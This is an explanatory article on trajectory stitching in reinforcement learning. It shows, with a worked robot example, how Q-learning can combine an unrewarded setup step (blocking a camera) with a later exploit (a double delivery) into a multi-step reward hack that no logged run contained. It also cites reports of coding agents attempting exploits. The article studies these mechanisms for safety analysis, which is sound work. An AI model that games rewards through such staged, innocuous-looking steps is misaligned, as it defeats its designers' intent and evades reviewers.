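# Trajectory stitching in value learning and multi-step reward hacking

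## Returns, learned values and multi-step reward hacking

Trajectory stitching is learning a strategy from pieces of different recorded runs, none of which contained the whole strategy. It can occur in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns from numerical rewards. For AI safety, the question is whether training can reinforce a two-part exploit that no recorded run showed. Suppose that in one run the agent makes a harmless-looking preparation but never uses it, and in another it carries out the cheat that such a preparation would make possible. A person who read both runs would find no complete exploit in either, yet the trained agent might carry one out, depending on how its learning method values a step whose reward comes later. The question also applies to language models that use tools, since developers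 typically put these through reinforcement learning too, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) notes.

### Trajectories, returns and values

At each step, the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward *r* and moves to the next state *s'*. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one complete run. The agent chooses actions using its policy, usually written π, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for each possible action.

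"State" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines it so that, given the current state and future inputs, the system's future does not depend on how it reached that state. Not every description of a situation meets this definition. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone controller that observes user demand but not its battery level. Two moments that look identical to this controller can have very different futures, so it cannot make good charging decisions. When a description does meet the definition, a learner can treat two runs as interchangeable from the moment they reach the same state.

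The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth about 0.86 at the start, and one that arrives after 17 steps about 0.84. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is completely short-sighted. The sum also has a recursive form, on which much of what follows depends:

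Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

In words, the return from now equals the present reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

A value is the expected return over the possible runs, which can differ because both the environment and the policy may involve chance. V(s) is the expected return from state *s* when the agent follows a given policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, a state can bring little reward and still have a high value, because good states tend to follow it. Preparatory steps, whether honest or dishonest, get their value from the states that follow them in the same way.

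Q-values are convenient because they directly define a policy, which is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Q-learning as a method that learns only the Q-values and leaves the policy implicit in them.

### What the estimates move towards

The learner does not know the true values and has to estimate them from experience. It keeps a current estimate and, after each new piece of data, moves it part of the way towards a target:

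new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

Here α is a small number, the learning rate. The methods that matter for stitching share this rule and differ in the target.

| Method | What it estimates | Target after a step from *s* to *s'* | When the target is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo learning | V(s) | G, the return observed in that run | At the end of the trajectory |
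| Temporal-difference (TD) learning | V(s) | r + γV(s') | After one step |
| Q-learning | Q(s, a) | r + γ max Q(s', a'), over all actions a' | After one step |

Monte Carlo learning estimates a state's value after a run ends, using the sum of the discounted rewards that followed that state. It can estimate Q-values in the same way, from the returns that followed a given action in a given state. TD learning starts from the recursive form of the return and replaces the part that has not happened yet with the learner's own estimate, V(s'). Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. The value of a final state is zero because no rewards follow it.

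*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, illustrates bootstrapping with a small example. A Q-learning agent moves along a line of three states and earns a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end. The discount is 0.9, all Q-values start at zero, and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate. In the first run, the agent eventually steps off the end, and the Q-value of that last move becomes 1. The Q-values of the earlier moves stay at zero because the estimates ahead of them were still zero when the agent made those moves. Value then spreads back one state per run. The move from the second state to the third gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the second run, and the move out of the first state gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the third.

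Monte Carlo learning has an apparent advantage here, since it would have credited every step of the first run as soon as that run ended. But the learner computed the 0.9 in the second run using only the move from the second state to the third and a value stored from the first run. The update would have been the same if the second run had ended there, before it earned any reward.

An observed return is an unbiased sample of the true value under the policy that produced it, but it is noisy because it adds up the effects of many chance events. A bootstrapped target is less noisy, but it is biased as long as V(s') is wrong. TD learning converges to the correct values under suitable conditions when the estimates are stored in a table with one entry per state, but it may diverge when a neural network represents them, a problem that Monte Carlo learning avoids.

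Many methods fall between one-step TD learning and Monte Carlo learning, so systems can rely on bootstrapping to different degrees. An *n*-step target uses the rewards observed over *n* steps and an estimate for the rest. For two steps, it is r + γr' + γ²V(s''), where r' is the reward on the second step and s'' is the state after it. TD(λ) averages over targets of all such lengths. Setting its parameter λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo learning.

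The Q-learning target uses the highest current Q-value among all actions available in *s'*, regardless of which action the agent took next in the recorded run. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, instead uses the Q-value of the action that the agent's current policy picks in *s'*, and so estimates how good that policy is. Q-learning estimates how good the best available behaviour would be, even if the data come from mediocre behaviour. With a table of values and suitably shrinking learning rates, its estimates provably converge to the correct values, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. That guarantee does not apply to a log in which some actions never appear.

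### Where the data come from

Learning is online when the agent collects new trajectories during training, and offline when it uses a fixed log. Separately, methods differ in which policy they evaluate. The policy that produced the trajectories is called the behaviour policy. On-policy methods estimate how good that policy is, or improve it gradually while it gathers the data. Off-policy methods learn about a different policy, usually a better one.

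The two distinctions are independent. Q-learning is off-policy, but people often run it online, with an agent that usually takes the highest-valued action and occasionally a random one. It can also learn from data collected by older versions of the agent, by a control system that doesn't learn, or, as Gammelli and colleagues add, by human demonstrators. Conversely, a Monte Carlo learner can use a fixed log and simply average the returns that the behaviour policy achieved.

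Online and offline learning differ considerably when no run has shown the exploit. An online agent that assigns a high value to a new strategy, rightly or wrongly, will soon try it. The attempt then enters the record with its actual reward, where a reviewer could find it. Offline training does not test the estimate, and the finished policy may follow a path that appears nowhere in the log. The opening question therefore matters most for offline learning. In online learning, it mostly concerns the period before the first attempt and what led the agent to make it.

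One family of offline methods does not use value estimates. A return-conditioned policy, such as Decision Transformer, learns by supervised learning to predict each action in a logged trajectory from the state and the return that followed. In use, the operator inputs a high return, and the policy outputs the actions it has learned to predict for such a return.

### Reward hacks that take more than one step

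These methods work from the reward and have no access to what the designer wanted. Bista stresses that the reward is a modelling choice and can be a bad one. When it is, behaviour that is optimal by the formula may be useless or harmful in the real system.

This is usually called reward hacking. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the term for cases where an agent gets a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. Other definitions require harm to the true objective. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish this objective from the proxy, the measurable stand-in used in training. They define reward hacking as optimisation that shifts the system towards outputs that score highest on the proxy while performance on the true objective suffers. They also report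 a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, which requires that optimising the proxy strictly lowers expected performance under the true reward.

The definitions disagree on some cases. Suppose an agent does its job as well as before but collects extra reward through a trick its designer would object to. This is reward hacking under Farquhar and colleagues' definition in *MONA*, but not under the formal definition, which requires performance to fall. The *MONA* definition is more useful for exploits that involve preparation, because it concerns how the agent obtained the reward.

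Farquhar and colleagues then distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacks. In a single-step reward hack, the policy receives a high reward for one undesired action. Their example is a chatbot that tells users what they already believe. In a multi-step reward hack, the undesired behaviour is a strategy spread over several steps that earns a high return. Two or more of its steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return, which means that the policy loses the return if it omits any of them and cannot earn it with only one.

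For example, suppose a hotel pays its cleaner a bonus for any day on which every room on the inspection list is clean by noon. One large room always takes too long, so in the morning the cleaner strikes it off the list, then later skips it, finishes by noon and collects the bonus. The cleaner needs both steps to get the bonus, because striking the room off and cleaning it anyway would mean finishing late, and skipping it while it is still on the list would mean a failed inspection. The steps that make the exploit possible, here the change to the list, form the setup segment, and the later steps that collect the undeserved reward form the exploit segment.

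Counting steps also requires a rule for where each one ends, since any action could otherwise be divided into any number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending at a reward, or at a response from the environment that the policy could use to adapt what it does next. A long program that a language model writes in one go is therefore a single step. If the model first writes the tests, has them scored, and then writes the program that must pass them, it takes two steps, as in one of their experiments.

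Under the definition, a multi-step reward hack can include steps that look suspicious on their own. A manager might notice a crossed-out room at once, and the scheme would still qualify. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up study, describes a narrower class, which should worry a reviewer most, of strategies whose steps are individually innocuous but jointly produce an outcome nobody intended.

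Length does not settle the matter either. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, records several attempted exploits by coding agents that took 30 to 40 steps or more. Of the 20 audited tasks, 15 drew at least one attempt. No attempt earned any reward, so none meets a definition that requires a high return. An agent can also wander for 40 steps and then cheat in a single one. The benchmark does show that current agents will pursue an exploit over dozens of steps, so the multi-step case is not just a theoretical worry. It gives no evidence about how the agents came to do this, or whether any learner had joined pieces of separate runs.

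The update target determines whether training reinforces a setup step. Crossing out the room earns the cleaner no immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues write the ordinary training objective as the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, so a setup step's benefit comes entirely from the second term. With γ = 0 that term vanishes, and nothing in the objective favours the setup. With γ close to 1, the credit for the setup depends on how the learner calculates future value. Monte Carlo learning uses the rewards that came later in the same run, while a learner that bootstraps uses its estimate for the next state, which may be based on entirely different runs.

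## How Q-learning joins two logged trajectories

Suppose one logged trajectory contains a segment from a state *s* to a state *w*, and another contains a segment from *w* to a reward. A learner stitches the two trajectories if its policy goes from *s* to *w* and then to the reward, although no single trajectory in the log does both in that order. The state *w*, where the two trajectories meet, is the crossing state.

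Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same definition for agents that have to reach a goal in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*. In what they call exact stitching, the training data include trajectories from a start to a waypoint and from that waypoint to the goal, but none from the start to the goal. The test is whether the agent can get from the start to the goal.

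Q-learning can use pieces of poor runs. *Offline RL with Observation Histories* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2023) gives the example of a failed run that shares a state with a successful one. The success gives the shared state a positive value, and Q-learning passes this value back to the action that led there in the failed run. In a stitched reward hack, the setup segment comes from the unrewarded run and the exploit segment from the rewarded one.

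### The delivery example

Suppose a robot is meant to deliver one parcel per run. A camera films the drop-off point, and the run ends as soon as the camera records a delivery. If the camera is blocked, the robot can deliver a second parcel and collect the reward for both. The double delivery counts as one action to keep the arithmetic short, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
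|---|---|---|---|
| A (camera clear) | deliver | 1 | The run ends |
| A (camera clear) | block the camera | 0 | State B |
| B (camera blocked) | stop | 0 | The run ends |
| B (camera blocked) | deliver twice | 2 | The run ends |

The log holds three trajectories:

- The setup run starts in A. The robot blocks the camera and then stops, for a return of 0.
- The exploit run starts in B, perhaps because someone left a box in front of the camera. The robot delivers twice, for a return of 2.
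- The honest run starts in A. The robot delivers one parcel, for a return of 1.

Blocking the camera and then delivering twice is a multi-step reward hack. Blocking earns nothing by itself, and the robot cannot deliver twice while the camera is clear. No logged run contains both steps.

A Q-learning agent learns from this log, processing the runs in the order given above. Its Q-values all start at zero, and its learning rate is 1.

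| Logged step | Target | After the first pass | After the second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, block | 0 + 0.9 × the highest Q-value in B | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| B, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, deliver twice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A, deliver | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After one pass, the best action in A is still to deliver, with a Q-value of 1 against 0 for blocking. On the second pass, the learner recomputes the target for blocking using Q(B, deliver twice), which is now 2. Q(A, block) rises to 1.8, above the value of the honest delivery. Further passes change nothing. The learned policy blocks the camera and then delivers twice.

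The update that produces the 1.8 uses only the first step of the setup run, so deleting the "stop" from the log would not change it. A Monte Carlo learner would instead value blocking at 0, the return that followed it in the setup run.

The learner never writes out the joined trajectory. Its only trace during training is a value of 1.8 stored for an action that earned no reward in the log.

### Where the idea comes from

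Bortkiewicz and colleagues trace exact stitching to dynamic programming, a method from the 1950s that computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Dynamic programming needs a model of the environment, meaning the probabilities of moving from one state to another, whereas TD learning makes the same kind of calculation from recorded experience.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave temporal-difference (TD) learning its first formal treatment. Sutton's example is a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises its prediction for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. Sutton traces the earliest well-known use of TD learning to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of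 each position using its evaluation of the next.

An exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* comes closer to stitching. A commuter who has driven home from the same office for years moves to a new building with a new car park, but still joins the highway at the same entrance. TD learning can estimate the new travel time as the time to reach the entrance plus the old estimate for the rest of the drive. The entrance is a crossing state, and its stored value comes entirely from trips that began at the old office.

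This ability is a main argument for offline reinforcement learning. *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* (Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) explains it with a maze in which the agent must get from A to D. No logged path goes all the way, but one path from A and another to D cross at point E. A value-based method can combine A-to-E with E-to-D. E plays the same role as state B in the delivery example.

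Kumar and colleagues call this the hallmark of methods that use Bellman backups (bootstrapped updates). They add that the joined pieces can be as short as single decisions. For example, a heating and ventilation controller could learn from the records of several buildings, each run badly in a different way, and combine the best decisions from all of them. By the same reasoning, the steps of an exploit could come from many runs.

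A log is likely to contain pieces of a strategy more often than the complete strategy. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a paper on learning to schedule jobs from poor or random schedules, notes that a random policy's chance of producing a particular trajectory falls exponentially with the trajectory's length. If a strategy needs ten correct choices between two options, a random policy makes all ten in an average of one run in 1,024, but it makes each single choice correctly in about half of the runs that reach it. The paper's learner produced better schedules than the policies that generated its data. This is consistent with stitching, although a learner can also improve on its data by generalising between similar situations.

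Most of these methods join segments implicitly, as in the delivery example. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes newer methods that join them explicitly, for instance by linking states in a graph or by using a generative model to combine high-value segments.

### Sharing a value and taking the maximum

Researchers use the word "stitching" for several abilities. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, separate three of them:

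- finding a good path that is rare in the data, by combining pieces of more common ones;
- evaluating policies other than the one that collected the data, and improving on them repeatedly;
- finding a path between two states that never occur in the same trajectory.

They attribute the repeated improvement to Q-learning alone. SARSA also has the other two abilities when it averages over the possible next actions instead of taking the best one.

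The delivery example relies on pooling and maximisation, which are easy to confuse. Pooling means that the learner keeps a single value for B and uses it for every run that passes through B. Maximisation means that it sets that value to the highest Q-value of any action in B.

Pooling data across trajectories is useful by itself because it makes value estimates less noisy. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) gives the example of a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. Few visitors click through and few of those buy, so counting each version's sales separately gives very noisy estimates. TD learning first estimates the chance of a sale at the checkout from all visitors together, then multiplies it by each version's click-through rate. In one of the paper's simulations, with runs of 120 steps, the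 squared error under TD learning was about five times smaller than under Monte Carlo learning for a state's value, and up to a hundred times smaller for the difference between two states' values. Such differences determine which action a policy prefers, so pooling can help even more with choosing actions than with predicting returns.

Pooling alone does not produce the exploit in the delivery example, however. Suppose the learner values B at the average value of the actions logged there. One run stopped and one delivered twice, so B is worth (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, and Q(A, block) is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is less than the honest delivery's value of 1. If the log contained a second copy of the exploit run, the average in B would rise to 4/3 and Q(A, block) to 1.2, so the learner would prefer the exploit. Averaging favours the exploit only when it makes up more than five-ninths of the actions logged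 in B, whereas maximisation favours it after a single occurrence, however many other runs stopped there.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, provide a method that can be set anywhere between the two. Implicit Q-learning values a state by an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to the higher values. A parameter τ controls the weighting. At τ = 0.5 the result is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the maximum over the logged actions. Applied to the delivery example, the three ways of valuing B give these results for Q(A, block), which has to exceed 1 for the exploit to win:

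| Value of B | 1 of 2 logged actions in B is the exploit | 2 of 3 | 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (τ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Expectile with τ = 0.9 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 0.9 |
| Maximum | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.7 for simulated walking robots and τ = 0.9 for mazes. With the original three-run log, either value would be high enough to favour blocking the camera. If only one in ten logged actions in B were the exploit, even τ = 0.9 would be slightly too low.

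The averaging learner still has separate Q-values for the two actions in B, 2 for delivering twice and 0 for stopping. If it now takes the best action in every state, its policy delivers honestly from A but would deliver twice from B. It does not go to B because it calculated the value of blocking as if it would act in B the way the logged runs did. If it evaluates its new policy and improves it once more, the value of B becomes 2, the value of blocking becomes 1.8, and the policy uses the exploit.

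One-step methods stop after the first improvement. Kumar and colleagues warn that these methods can join segments but often join the wrong ones, because they don't account for how their later behaviour will change. In this case, that limitation protects the designer against a multi-step reward hack.

Methods that improve the policy only once are a realistic choice. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues found in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) that one round of improvement beat the published results of repeated improvement on most of the robot-control tasks they tried. The notable exception was data from random behaviour, which contains few good complete runs.

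Mazes show the opposite pattern. Kostrikov and colleagues first tested a small U-shaped maze, using a log of one optimal run and 99 random ones. The one-step method's values faded too quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor. Implicit Q-learning with τ = 0.95 came close to the true optimal values. Because the log included a complete optimal run, this result shows the advantage of a target near the maximum, but not stitching in the strict sense.

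They then used a set of larger mazes with few or no near-optimal runs in the log. On the two largest, implicit Q-learning scored 39.6 and 47.5, while the one-step method scored 0 on both. These results seem to be stronger evidence of stitching, but they don't prove that every successful route was new. Ghugare and colleagues later found that, in the standard maze datasets, pairs of start and goal that were supposed never to occur together sometimes did.

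Ghugare and colleagues also show that collecting more data may not reveal the complete strategy. In their five-state example, two policies collect the data, and their routes meet in state 3. Neither policy ever travels from state 2 to state 4, so no trajectory will contain that route, however many are recorded. Dynamic programming still finds the route by passing value back from state 4 to state 3, and from state 3 to state 2.

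The same can happen with the delivery robot. If one policy chose at random in both states, about a quarter of its runs from A would contain the complete exploit, so the log would soon include one. But suppose the setup runs come from a policy that always stops after blocking the camera, and the exploit runs come from a policy that always starts with the camera blocked. Then no run would contain the complete exploit, however many were logged.

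### Longer setups

Suppose the robot needs *k* unrewarded steps to block the camera, such as fetching a box and carrying it across the room. The discount applies once for each step, so the first setup action is worth 2 × 0.9ᵏ. This is 1.06 at *k* = 6, just above the value of the honest delivery, and 0.96 at *k* = 7. The exploit therefore has the higher value when the setup takes six steps or fewer.

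The limit depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.99, the exploit is worth more than the honest delivery for setups of up to 68 steps. With γ = 0.5, a single setup step reduces the exploit's value to 1, equal to the honest delivery's. The size of the undeserved reward matters much less, because the longest profitable setup grows only with the logarithm of that reward. With γ = 0.9, doubling the exploit's reward from 2 to 4 extends the limit from 6 steps to 13.

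These figures assume maximisation in every state along the way. Averaging over the logged actions gives long setups much lower values. Suppose half of the logged actions in every state after the first abandon the setup and earn nothing. The value is then multiplied by 0.45 per setup step instead of 0.9, so after two steps it is 0.41 instead of 1.62. Values in the U-shaped maze fade in the same way, on a larger scale.

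Long setups can also take longer to learn, because one-step updates pass value back one state at a time. The number of passes needed over the log depends on the order of the updates. Assume again a learning rate of 1 and Q-values that start at zero, with one setup run containing all *k* steps.

| Order of the updates | Passes for a 1-step setup | Passes for a 6-step setup |
|---|---|---|
| Setup run from start to end, then the exploit run | 2 | 7 |
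| Exploit run, then the setup run from start to end | 1 | 6 |
| Exploit run, then the setup run from end to start | 1 | 1 |

When the learner works through the setup run from start to end, it updates the early steps before the later ones have received any value, so each pass moves the value back by only one step. If it works backwards instead, each update can use the value it has just computed. Many systems store past steps and draw them at random, which moves the value back faster than the forward order but more slowly than the backward order. The learner needs more passes if its learning rate is below 1.

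In this example, the update order does not affect the final values, but it does affect what the policy does if training stops early. For a six-step setup in the slowest order, the first setup action still has a value of zero after six passes, and the policy delivers honestly. On the seventh pass the value jumps to 1.06, and the policy switches to the exploit. Its behaviour from A gives no warning of the switch, even though value had been moving closer to A with every pass.

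### What the example takes for granted

The delivery example works so neatly because it meets several conditions that real training may not.

The setup run and the exploit run have to meet in a state that the learner treats as the same and that is actually the same in every way that affects the future. If the box covered the whole lens in the exploit run but only half of it in the setup run, the value of 2 would not carry over. Cheikhi and Russo make the same point about their web pages. The pooled estimate is biased if the chance of a sale at the checkout depends on which version the customer saw. Bortkiewicz and colleagues add that outside small, table-like problems, trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state.

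Both segments also have to be in the log. Without the exploit run, Q(B, deliver twice) would stay at its starting value of zero, so blocking would have a value of zero too. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* notes that a cautious offline method has no grounds for giving a high value to an action missing from the data. The policy must also be able to carry out the setup reliably. If half of the attempts to block the camera ended the run with no reward, blocking would have a value of only 0.9.

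The estimates must be accurate enough to rank the actions correctly. The learner prefers blocking to the honest delivery only if it values B above 1.11, so an estimate of 1.1 instead of 2 would hide the exploit. An overestimate could make the robot block the camera when doing so gains it nothing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that repeated improvement spreads errors through the states along with the useful signal, and that it helps when the data cover the relevant actions well enough to keep the errors small.

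Finally, the log has to contain the undeserved reward for the exploit. The value of 1.8 for blocking the camera comes entirely from the reward of 2 in the exploit run. If someone had noticed the double delivery and changed its reward to 0, the best value in B would be 0, and the robot would have no reason to block the camera.

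## What Monte Carlo learning can credit to a preparatory action

A Monte Carlo learner trained on the same three delivery runs learns only the second half of the exploit. It sets each Q-value to the average return that followed the action in the log, where each action occurs once.

| Logged action | Rewards from there to the end of the run | Monte Carlo value | Q-learning value |
|---|---|---|---|
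| A, block | 0, then 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| A, deliver | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, deliver twice | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two methods assign different values only to blocking the camera. Its Monte Carlo value is 0 because the robot blocked the camera in only one run and then stopped. The resulting policy never blocks the camera, so it delivers one parcel from A. When it finds the camera already blocked, it exploits the fault and delivers two.

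*Monte Carlo Methods*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, explains that a Monte Carlo estimate for one state does not build on the estimate for any other. A thousand more exploit runs that start with the camera blocked would therefore leave Q(A, block) at 0, whereas a TD learner that averages over the logged actions in B would prefer blocking after one more such run.

The Monte Carlo value of blocking the camera rises only if the log gains runs in which the robot blocks it and then delivers twice. If a share *p* of the blocking runs continue with two deliveries, blocking is worth 1.8*p*, which exceeds the honest delivery's value of 1 when *p* is above five-ninths. The averaging TD learner has the same threshold but counts every action logged in B, however the robot got there. This assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action, since a large neural network can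 also link runs by giving similar estimates to similar situations.

### One round of improvement

The Monte Carlo policy in the delivery example is a case of one-step improvement. The learner estimates how well the logged behaviour did from each state and action, then takes the action with the highest estimate in every state. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe this as a single pass through a loop that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) applies the same idea by learning the behaviour policy's values during training and choosing the highest-valued action only at deployment. According to that paper, a single improvement does not generally guarantee optimal behaviour. In the delivery example, the improvement changes what the robot does in B but not the estimated value of reaching B.

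Repeating the loop on the same log would not help a Monte Carlo learner, which would need new runs from the robot. The improved policy would earn a discounted return of 1.8 if it blocked the camera, but no logged run has that return. A TD learner can calculate that return from the existing log by updating the value of B under the improved policy.

One-step methods can use TD learning instead of Monte Carlo values. Brandfonbrener and colleagues did this, so their method could share information between runs. On the six maze datasets that Kostrikov and colleagues used, its scores still totalled only 125.3, compared with 378.0 for implicit Q-learning, and all but 0.3 of its total came from the two datasets for the smallest maze. Bootstrapping alone was therefore not enough on the larger mazes, where the learner also had to account for its own better behaviour later in the route.

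The one-step method needs few good runs to do well on other tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed data from a random policy and a moderately good one for a simulated running robot. Repeated improvement did better than the one-step method with only random data, but a small share of data from the better policy put the one-step method ahead. A one-step learner can do well when the behaviour policy already carries out most of a strategy, and this would apply to exploits too.

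### Finding the exploit online

Monte Carlo learning can still find the exploit if the robot keeps collecting new runs. It can then learn the strategy in rounds, starting with the last step.

Suppose every run starts in A. The robot blocks the camera in 10% of runs and delivers twice in 1% of those, so the complete exploit occurs in about one run in 1,000. By the time it first occurs, the robot has typically blocked the camera about 100 times, so the average return for blocking rises only to about 1.8 / 100 = 0.018. The same run has a much larger effect in B, where delivering twice now has a value of 2 and stopping has a value of 0, so the learner changes its policy in B first.

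From then on, almost every run that blocks the camera also delivers twice, so the complete exploit occurs in about one run in 10. Blocking now regularly earns a return of 1.8, and its estimated value starts to rise.

The first round goes faster if some runs start in B, for instance because someone left a box in front of the camera. The robot discovers the double delivery after about 100 such runs, even if it has never blocked the camera itself. After that, it needs only about 10 runs from A, rather than 1,000, to complete the full exploit for the first time.

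The policy starts to prefer blocking sooner if the learner gives less weight to old returns. The basic algorithm in *Monte Carlo Methods* averages all the returns for an action, including those from earlier, worse policies. After 100 blocking runs that return 0, it takes another 126 that return 1.8 each to bring the average above 1. If the policy blocks in one run out of 10, that takes about 1,260 runs. *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives a version with a constant learning rate, which suits changing conditions better because old returns gradually lose weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the estimate exceeds 1 after eight successful blocking runs, or about 80 runs in total.

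If Q-learning has stored the steps of the 100 unsuccessful blocking runs, it can recompute the target for blocking as soon as it learns that B is worth 2, and raise the value of blocking to 1.8 without a new run. The Monte Carlo learner has to sample the whole strategy before it credits blocking. A reviewer who read all of the Monte Carlo learner's runs could therefore find a complete exploit before training began to favour blocking.

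Longer setups make this requirement much harder to meet. Suppose the robot needs three setup steps and tries each one 10% of the time. Even after it has learned what to do in B, it completes the setup in only one run in 1,000. Starting some runs partway through the setup would help, because the robot could then learn the last setup step first and work backwards. It would need only one new exploratory choice at each stage.

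*Monte Carlo Methods* describes a stronger form of this idea, called exploring starts, in which every state-action pair has some chance of starting a run. The chapter argues, without a full proof, that a Monte Carlo learner with exploring starts can settle only on an optimal policy. If the optimal policy under the reward formula is an exploit, the learner will end up with it. Developers can sometimes arrange such starts in a simulator, but rarely when an agent learns in the real world.

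### Reweighting the returns in a fixed log

Monte Carlo learners can also evaluate a policy that did not produce the data, using a technique called importance sampling. It weights each return by how much more or less likely the rest of the run would be under the new policy. The weight is a product with one factor for each later action:

weight = product of π(a|s) / b(a|s)

Here π is the policy under evaluation and *b* is the behaviour policy. If π would never take one of the later actions, the weight is zero and the run has no influence.

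Suppose a single policy produced the log by choosing at random between the two actions in A and in B. After blocking the camera, half of the runs stop and the other half deliver twice. Without reweighting, the average return for blocking is 0.9. If the new policy always delivers twice in B, the runs that stop get a weight of 0 and the others get a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2. The weighted average is (0 × 0 + 2 × 1.8) / 2 = 1.8, the same value that Q-learning finds.

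This correction works only because some runs contain the whole exploit. In the original three-run log, the only blocking run ended with a stop, so its weight is zero and no data remain to estimate the value of blocking. The table gives that value under each method for the two kinds of log. The TD learner in the table averages over the logged actions in B.

| Method | Q(A, block) if setup and exploit occur only in separate runs | Q(A, block) if one policy chose at random |
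|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0 | 0.9 |
| Monte Carlo with importance sampling | No estimate | 1.8 |
| TD learning, averaging in B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Q-learning | 1.8 | 1.8 |

With many runs from one random policy, the ordinary Monte Carlo learner and the averaging TD learner give the same estimates, because both estimate that policy's value. Their estimates differ when the setup and the exploit come from different runs. Importance sampling lets a Monte Carlo learner evaluate better choices in B, but it cannot add a run in which the robot blocked the camera and then made those choices.

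The textbook's version for learning an optimal policy learns only from the tails of runs, because it works backwards from the end of each run and stops at the first action that its current policy would not take. Setup steps come early, so they are the least likely to get any credit. Reweighting also becomes unreliable over long runs. If the exploit required ten random choices between two options after the setup, only one run in 1,024 would count, and its return would have a weight of 1,024.

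### How much pooling improves the estimates

Cheikhi and Russo work out how much accuracy a TD learner gains by sharing data between runs. They assume the learner uses a table of values to evaluate a fixed policy from a large set of independent runs, and that each state contains everything relevant to the future. An action can count as a state in their analysis, so "A, block" can be one of the starting points.

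They first define a coupling coefficient for two states, *s* and *s'*:

C(s, s') = expected visits to *s'* after a visit to *s* / expected visits to *s'* in total

If C(s, s') is 1, every visit to *s'* comes after a visit to *s*, so no other runs can add information about what happens after *s'*. If it is 0.1, 90% of the visits to *s'* come from runs that had not been through *s*.

The inverse trajectory pooling coefficient, C(s), is a weighted average of C(s, s') over the states that can follow *s*, including *s* itself. The weight on each *s'* is proportional to

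expected visits to *s'* from *s* × variance of the next reward plus the next state's value

A state therefore counts for more if runs from *s* often visit it and if what happens there is hard to predict. The word "inverse" is there because a smaller coefficient means more pooling. Their theorem gives the ratio of the two methods' mean squared errors as the number of runs grows:

TD error for *s* / Monte Carlo error for *s* → C(s)

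Suppose half of the runs that reach B do so because the robot blocked the camera, and the other half because a box was already there. Suppose also that the robot then chooses at random between stopping and delivering twice. Blocking always earns 0 and always leads to B, so it adds no uncertainty, and all the weight is on B. Since half of the visits to B come after blocking, the coefficient for blocking the camera is 1/2.

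A direct calculation gives the same answer. With 100 runs of each kind, the Monte Carlo learner estimates the value of blocking from 100 outcomes in B, while the TD learner uses all 200, which halves the variance. If nine-tenths of the visits to B came from runs with a box, the coefficient would be 1/10 and the TD learner's squared error would be a tenth of the Monte Carlo learner's.

Under these assumptions, both methods converge to 0.9 for blocking, which is below the value of an honest delivery, so more accurate estimates do not necessarily favour the exploit. The theorem concerns how quickly a learner can estimate the value of the logged behaviour, and it does not cover the maximisation that leads Q-learning to favour the exploit.

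It also assumes that the robot's behaviour in B does not depend on how it got there. If the policy that blocks the camera always stops afterwards, the Monte Carlo value of 0 is correct for that policy, and the TD value of 0.9 mixes in the behaviour of a different policy. For a stitched exploit, this mixing matters more than the reduction in noise.

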